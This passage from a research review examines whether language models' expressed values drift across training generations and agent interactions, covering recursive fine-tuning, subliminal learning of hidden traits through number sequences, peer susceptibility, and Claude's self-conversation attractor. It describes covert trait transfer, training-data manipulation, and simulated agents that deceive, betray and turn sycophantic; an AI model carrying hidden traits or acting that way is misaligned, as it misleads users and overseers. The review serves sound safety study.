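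The exact position of neutral therefore matters. The team compared the Llama model's quality scores with human ratings but did not report doing the same for its political scores. If the model places the midpoint a few points too far to the right, some of the apparent amplification and reversal would be movement towards the true centre. The decline of extreme tweets depends much less on the midpoint.

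The researchers found a change in the political content that successive models produce, which would matter in its own right if people read it. The experiment does not show that the models' political values changed. A model fine-tuned on senators' tweets writes more tweets in that style, and the researchers did not ask it which policies it would support or give it a decision to make.

In their ethics statement, Kovač and colleagues note that someone who manipulates the training data can change both the size and the direction of such shifts. They leave it to users to apply this ethically, for instance by using recursive training to keep models aligned with ethical standards. Using it this way would require evidence about ethical behaviour, which the paper does not provide. The limitations they list include the small models, the restriction to English text and US politics, and the absence of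 people who might stop using a model that writes badly. They also used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.

### Do traits grow from one model to the next?

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, measured traits more directly and went beyond supervised fine-tuning. They gave a first model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a general tendency to give harmful advice. They then trained further models in sequence, each on the previous model's output, and had another model score the models' answers to 12 questions per trait.

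When each new model started afresh and learned by imitation, traits mostly stayed level or faded. With enough data, one trait persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. Traits rarely grew, and small changes in the setup could stop them from growing. In one case, optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but faded when it had learned from 26. In a variant that used free-form documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Where traits grew, the models usually became less coherent, and one ended up repeating lucky emojis.

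Preference training gave a different result. The researchers trained each model to favour its predecessor's answers over those of the original model. When they also carried the weights over from round to round, some traits grew steadily while the answers stayed fairly coherent. Restarting from the original model each round almost always prevented this growth. Roe and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit how many successive rounds of preference training they run on one model.

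The loop with the senators' tweets restarts every time and uses imitation, so it belongs to the safer kind. Its fading extremes fit the results of Roe and colleagues, but it is little evidence of what happens when a company keeps updating one model on users' preferences. Imitation isn't always harmless. Roe and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which a political bias grew as GPT-2, a much older model, trained on its own articles. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), a fairness gap in predicting people's occupations from their biographies generally widened over rounds of training on synthetic text. This happened before scores on a general knowledge test fell significantly, so a developer who watched only that test would have noticed too late.

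### Traits hidden in unrelated data

All these studies look for a trait in text that could plausibly express it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can also pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the standard experiment, as Feng and colleagues describe it, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student often starts naming the owl as its favourite animal.

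Cloud and colleagues concluded that this requires teacher and student to share a base model. Their theoretical reason was that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other on any data tends to move it towards the other in general. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found transfer through numbers between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, so a shared base is not necessary.

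In this setting, preferences still pass from teacher to student much more readily when the two share a base model. With small Pythia models, 97% of students trained by a teacher with the same base showed a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student. Among those, the median gain in the probability of naming it was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. Between Pythia and another model family, OLMo, they were 14% and 2.5 points. The advantage of a shared base was no longer consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which carry more information than finished text.

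Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The add-on's "rank" sets how much it can change. They found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights and was weak when the rank was very low or very high. Feng and colleagues traced the weakness at low ranks to a poorly chosen learning rate. With about 26,000 examples, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, against 3% for a fully trained student. With 500,000 examples, full training also transferred the preference strongly. The evidence now favours Feng and colleagues on this point.

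Nief and colleagues also found that one student named the wolf in about 50% of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the student's training, but in only 13% when the test used none, close to the original 9%. A test can therefore miss a trait if its prompt differs from the one used in training.

Kovač and colleagues drew a new base model each generation, which would therefore weaken subliminal learning without ruling it out. There were four bases, so a new model has a one in four chance of sharing its predecessor's. The pool also holds text from all earlier generations, so on average about a quarter of the generated text comes from models with the same base. The small amount of data is another obstacle, since each model saw only 4,000 texts, many of them written by people, and Feng and colleagues found that even 10,000 generated examples were enough for subliminal learning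 only at low ranks.

Kovač and colleagues repeated the political experiment with the same base model in every generation, and the results barely changed. This is inconclusive because political lean is visible in the tweets, so later models can pick it up by ordinary imitation. A proper test would give the first model a trait that its tweets do not reveal, then question later models about it, comparing chains that use one base model with chains that use several.

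## Do values change when language model agents interact?

The story and telephone game experiments measured only the texts that agents passed on. Other studies have asked the agents questions directly, including an early one by the Flowers team that did not involve Moulin-Frier.

### How steady expressed values are to begin with

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an unrelated conversation alters the values a model expresses. Each of 21 models from six families first exchanged a few messages with a copy of itself that played a human user, on a topic such as a joke, a chess opening or the Battle of Hastings. The model then answered a 40-item questionnaire about ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, power and tradition.

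In one version, the model played 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction in turn. The researchers ranked the characters on each value and checked whether the ranking stayed the same when the topic changed. For example, they checked whether Gandalf still scored higher than Sauron on benevolence after a chat about chess. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order never changed. Even in the most stable model, a version of Mixtral, the characters' order changed more between topics than people's order did over several years. The model's correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.57 for children followed from age 10 to 12 and 0.66 for adults followed from 20 to 28.

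Longer conversations made this worse, with Mixtral's correlation falling from 0.42 to 0.16 as the number of messages rose from 3 to 43. Each character still ranked its own ten values in much the same order from one topic to another, so the characters were becoming more alike, which a separate analysis confirmed. Their answers about values look like they were converging on an attractor. When it had no character to play, Mixtral kept its order of values equally well in short and long conversations. It therefore seems to have stopped playing the characters as conversations grew longer and returned to its usual value profile. The team suspects that fine-tuning models as assistants causes this.

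Questionnaire answers also predicted behavior only weakly. When the characters could give a beggar up to ten coins, those whose answers were more benevolent tended to give more, but the correlation stayed below 0.3 even for Mixtral. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the study still gives later experimenters a reason to include a control conversation on a neutral topic, since expressed values can shift without anyone arguing for it.

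### How an unbiased agent can produce a biased group

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies how groups of agents settle on a convention. It uses the naming game. In each round, two agents drawn at random each pick a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent sees its last five rounds, but its prompt does not mention a wider population. Groups of 24 agents each came to use a single letter, whether they ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or on any of three versions of Llama.

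No letter is better than another, so each should win about equally often, but some won much more often than others. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance, yet their populations favoured M.

The bias came from how agents reacted to past rounds. After a match, an agent almost always kept its letter, and after one mismatch it almost always switched. After two mismatches in a row, agents treated the two letters differently. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had played Q against M, and then M against Q, chose Q next in only 45%. This gave M a small lead by the third round, and the lead grew because M earned points more often as more agents used it.

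Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test alignment in groups as well as in single models. But single agents already had the bias, though it appeared only in their responses to certain histories, so testing an agent with an empty memory misses it.

The researchers then added agents that always used the rival letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn an established convention, depending on the model and the letter. A convention's stability so far therefore doesn't show whether it is very fragile or very hard to overturn.

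The experiment does not test the inference from texts to values, because letters have no moral content and agents earned points simply for agreeing. Ashery and colleagues propose replacing the letters with norms about gender or race. Until somebody does, the result is mainly a reason not to assume that agents with acceptable individual answers will form acceptable norms together.

### Planting a value and tracing it

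Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured how much agents influence each other's expressed values. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each of 56 values, such as "Should everyone have the same opportunities in society?" for equality. Another model scored every answer from 0 (rejects the value) to 10 (endorses it).

In the basic test, an agent read five other agents' answers to a question and then gave its own. The researchers had prompted some of the five to champion the value or to reject it. By varying how many they prompted, they could fit a line:

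*y* = *β* × *x* + *c*

Here *x* is the average score of the answers the agent read, and *y* is the score of its own answer. The slope *β* is the agent's susceptibility. If *β* is 0.5, a four-point fall in the others' average lowers the agent's score by two points.

Average susceptibility was 0.61 for Google's Gemma 3 27B, 0.56 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B. A prompt telling agents to give weight to others' views generally raised susceptibility. More variety among the five answers generally raised it too, even when their average score hardly changed.

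The slope *β* plays the same role as in the telephone game, so if agents kept answering one another according to the same line, their scores would settle at *c* / (1 − *β*). After five steps, 90% of an introduced shift would remain with a *β* of 0.98, and almost none with a *β* of 0.28. Liu and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they arranged agents in successive layers of five and altered only the first layer. The shift persisted for a value with a *β* of 0.98 and soon vanished for one with a *β* of 0.28.

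This supports part of the inference from text attractors. Expressed values can also settle, and whether a disturbance fades or persists depends on the value. Because the researchers introduced the disturbance, the result provides no evidence that values drift without one.

Socially minded values changed least. In Qwen3-8B, susceptibility averaged 0.45 for the group that contains benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), compared with 0.61 to 0.62 for the other three groups. The highest estimate for any one value was 1.05, for preserving one's public image (95% interval 0.73 to 1.44). Liu and colleagues' explanation is that societies widely share prosocial values and treat them as central, whereas the importance of image or status depends on the situation.

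They did not test this explanation, and some of their results fit it poorly. Hedonism, which is hardly a central social norm, was as resistant as universalism, at 0.42. The item for social power was also among the most resistant. Fine-tuning might instead have given models firm answers on certain subjects, whether for or against, but this is also a conjecture.

The team attributes roughly two thirds of the movement in agents' scores to the values in the planted answers rather than to their confident tone. It based this estimate on ten values, comparing the planted answers with equally assertive answers that had no value content. An agent's score moved over a range of about 6.1 points with the planted answers and 1.9 with the value-free ones.

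The standard prompt told agents to examine the others' solutions and give "an updated answer", so an agent whose answer moved towards its peers' was partly following instructions. Nobody checked whether the change lasted once agents could no longer see the other answers, or whether it affected their answers to questions the group had not discussed.

A more realistic test used a writing team of three Qwen3-8B agents. A planner outlined an opinion piece, a drafter wrote it, and a reviser polished it without adding claims. When the researchers told only the planner to value detachment from worldly concerns, the texts scored 7, 7 and 6.9 out of 7 for detachment at the three stages. Without the instruction, they scored 3 at every stage. No spontaneous drift appeared, but three tightly constrained steps are a weak test of it, since attraction in the telephone game was stronger in long chains with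 freer tasks. The scores also measure only the text, since the drafter and reviser could follow the outline without adopting its values.

### Agents that miss their assigned values

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, looked for value drift over repeated conversations. They based 1,238 agents on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each agent's profile included its position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values (which put security first) to self-expression values. Each agent had about six conversations, debating subjects such as the retirement age and water limits for farmers. After each conversation, the agent stored a summary that included the likely effect on its values, which it read before the next conversation.

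A separate model judged the values each agent expressed. The stricter of two scoring rules required an agent to lean clearly towards its assigned side.

| Model | Expressed its assigned values at the start | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

So more than half of the agents failed before interaction could have changed them much. Agents with a persuasive style had three to five times the odds of failing. In a smaller test with 82 agents, removing personal details such as age and religion raised the share of faithful GPT-4o agents to 71%, so these details had apparently interfered with the assigned values.

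The final population differed considerably from the one the researchers had specified. The share of agents that were both traditional and survival-minded rose from 10% to 18% with GPT-4o, 37% with Gemini and 39% with Gemma. Agents with balanced positions on both scales became rarer with all three models. These figures compare the assigned profiles with the final ones, so they reflect both poor role-playing at the start and later drift. Since few agents drifted, most of the difference was probably present from the start.

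This partly supports the inference from text attractors, because the models' own tendencies overrode many of the starting values, as an attractor would. But they did so almost at once, with little of the slow accumulation seen in the telephone game.

The drift figures may be too low. Atif and colleagues compared each agent's first two conversations with its whole history, including those two. Each agent had about six conversations, so roughly a third of the "after" material also appeared in the "before" material, which would hide some gradual change.

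The contrast with *ValueFlow* is smaller than it looks. Liu and colleagues encouraged movement by asking agents to update their answers after reading five others, several of which might push the same way. The setup used by Atif and colleagues discouraged movement, because agents considered whether they wanted to win the other person over and each new partner could push in a different direction. As in the story experiments, the wording of the instructions may matter as much as the interaction itself.

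### What a change in the mix of values can do

Small individual shifts might still matter if what happens to a group depends on how many of its members hold a value. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, tested this in a simulated community of 25 GPT-4o agents. Each day the agents chose among three factories, shared the output with their co-workers and consumed some resources to stay alive. They could also send messages, give resources away or attack one another. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken one value at a time in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the agents.

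Weakening benevolence or security in every agent made the population collapse quickly. Emphasising power kept the population small, while weakening tradition made the community more robust.

The population changed abruptly, rather than in proportion to the number of altered agents, when about 25% had weakened benevolence and when about 75% had a stronger desire for power. Weakening benevolence also shrank the estimated gap between the community's stable size and the size below which it tends to collapse from 19 residents to about 5, so a much smaller loss could start a collapse.

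Communities that placed more emphasis on power had more betrayal and deception, as one might expect, but those that placed more emphasis on benevolence had more sycophancy. GPT-5 labelled these behaviours, and Zhang and colleagues caution that it may share biases with the agents it judged.

The experiment can show what value drift might lead to, but not whether it happens, because the prompts fixed the agents' values throughout. The thresholds come from a community with scarce resources and no institutions, where survival depends heavily on cooperation, so software agents working in an office might have no such threshold. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the exact numbers vary with the model.

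### Claude talking to Claude

The best-known attractor in a deployed model appeared without any planted values. Anthropic described it in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on testing the model. Researchers connected two instances and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They moved on to effusive gratitude and then, in most cases by turn 30, to cosmic unity, Sanskrit, emoji or near-silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 transcripts analysed, an average of about 96 times in each.

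In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the conversations recalls that they all seemed to follow a very similar pattern. Anthropic called the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

These conversations all began with similar invitations, so they show that the model reliably ends up in the same state, but not that it gets there from very different starting points. Anthropic's automated behavioural tests are better evidence on that point, because the model had specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, and still entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions. In one example, it began by planning a criminal network on the dark web and ended with Buddhist phrases about emptiness.

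When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns on average, usually before the spiritual phase. Short tests could therefore miss the end state, just as a single rewriting could in the telephone game.

*Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online summary of a later comparison of seven Claude models, indicates that the topic conversations end up on differs between models. The most common topic was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%), and "performativity" for Opus 4.6 (about 46%). One model's attractor is thus a poor guide to its successor's, even when both come from the same company.

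The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the state as a slight bias that grows through repetition, and compares it to Chinese whispers played with AI-generated images. The telephone game experiments offer the same kind of explanation, but Anthropic's account of the state refers only to social media posts, not to these experiments.

The case supports the idea that interaction alone can move a deployed model far from where it started, but the changes were mainly in topic and mood. Abandoning a harmful role was a welcome change in behaviour, but Anthropic did not report testing whether the instances would make different moral choices after reaching the state.

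### What these researchers take from Moulin-Frier's work

Two of the studies above cite Moulin-Frier's group. *Stick to your Role!*, whose lead author, Kovač, also worked on the telephone game, cites that study as a reason to evaluate models over many turns. It also mentions the earlier story experiment as an example of giving personalities to simulated populations. Ashery and colleagues, who have no such connection to the group, suggest that their results on overturned conventions could prompt similar research on chains of communicating agents.

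Both treat the experiments as a source of methods and questions, not as evidence that values drift. Liu and colleagues' susceptibility slope comes closest to the telephone game's measure of attraction, but they cite neither paper and appear to have developed it independently.
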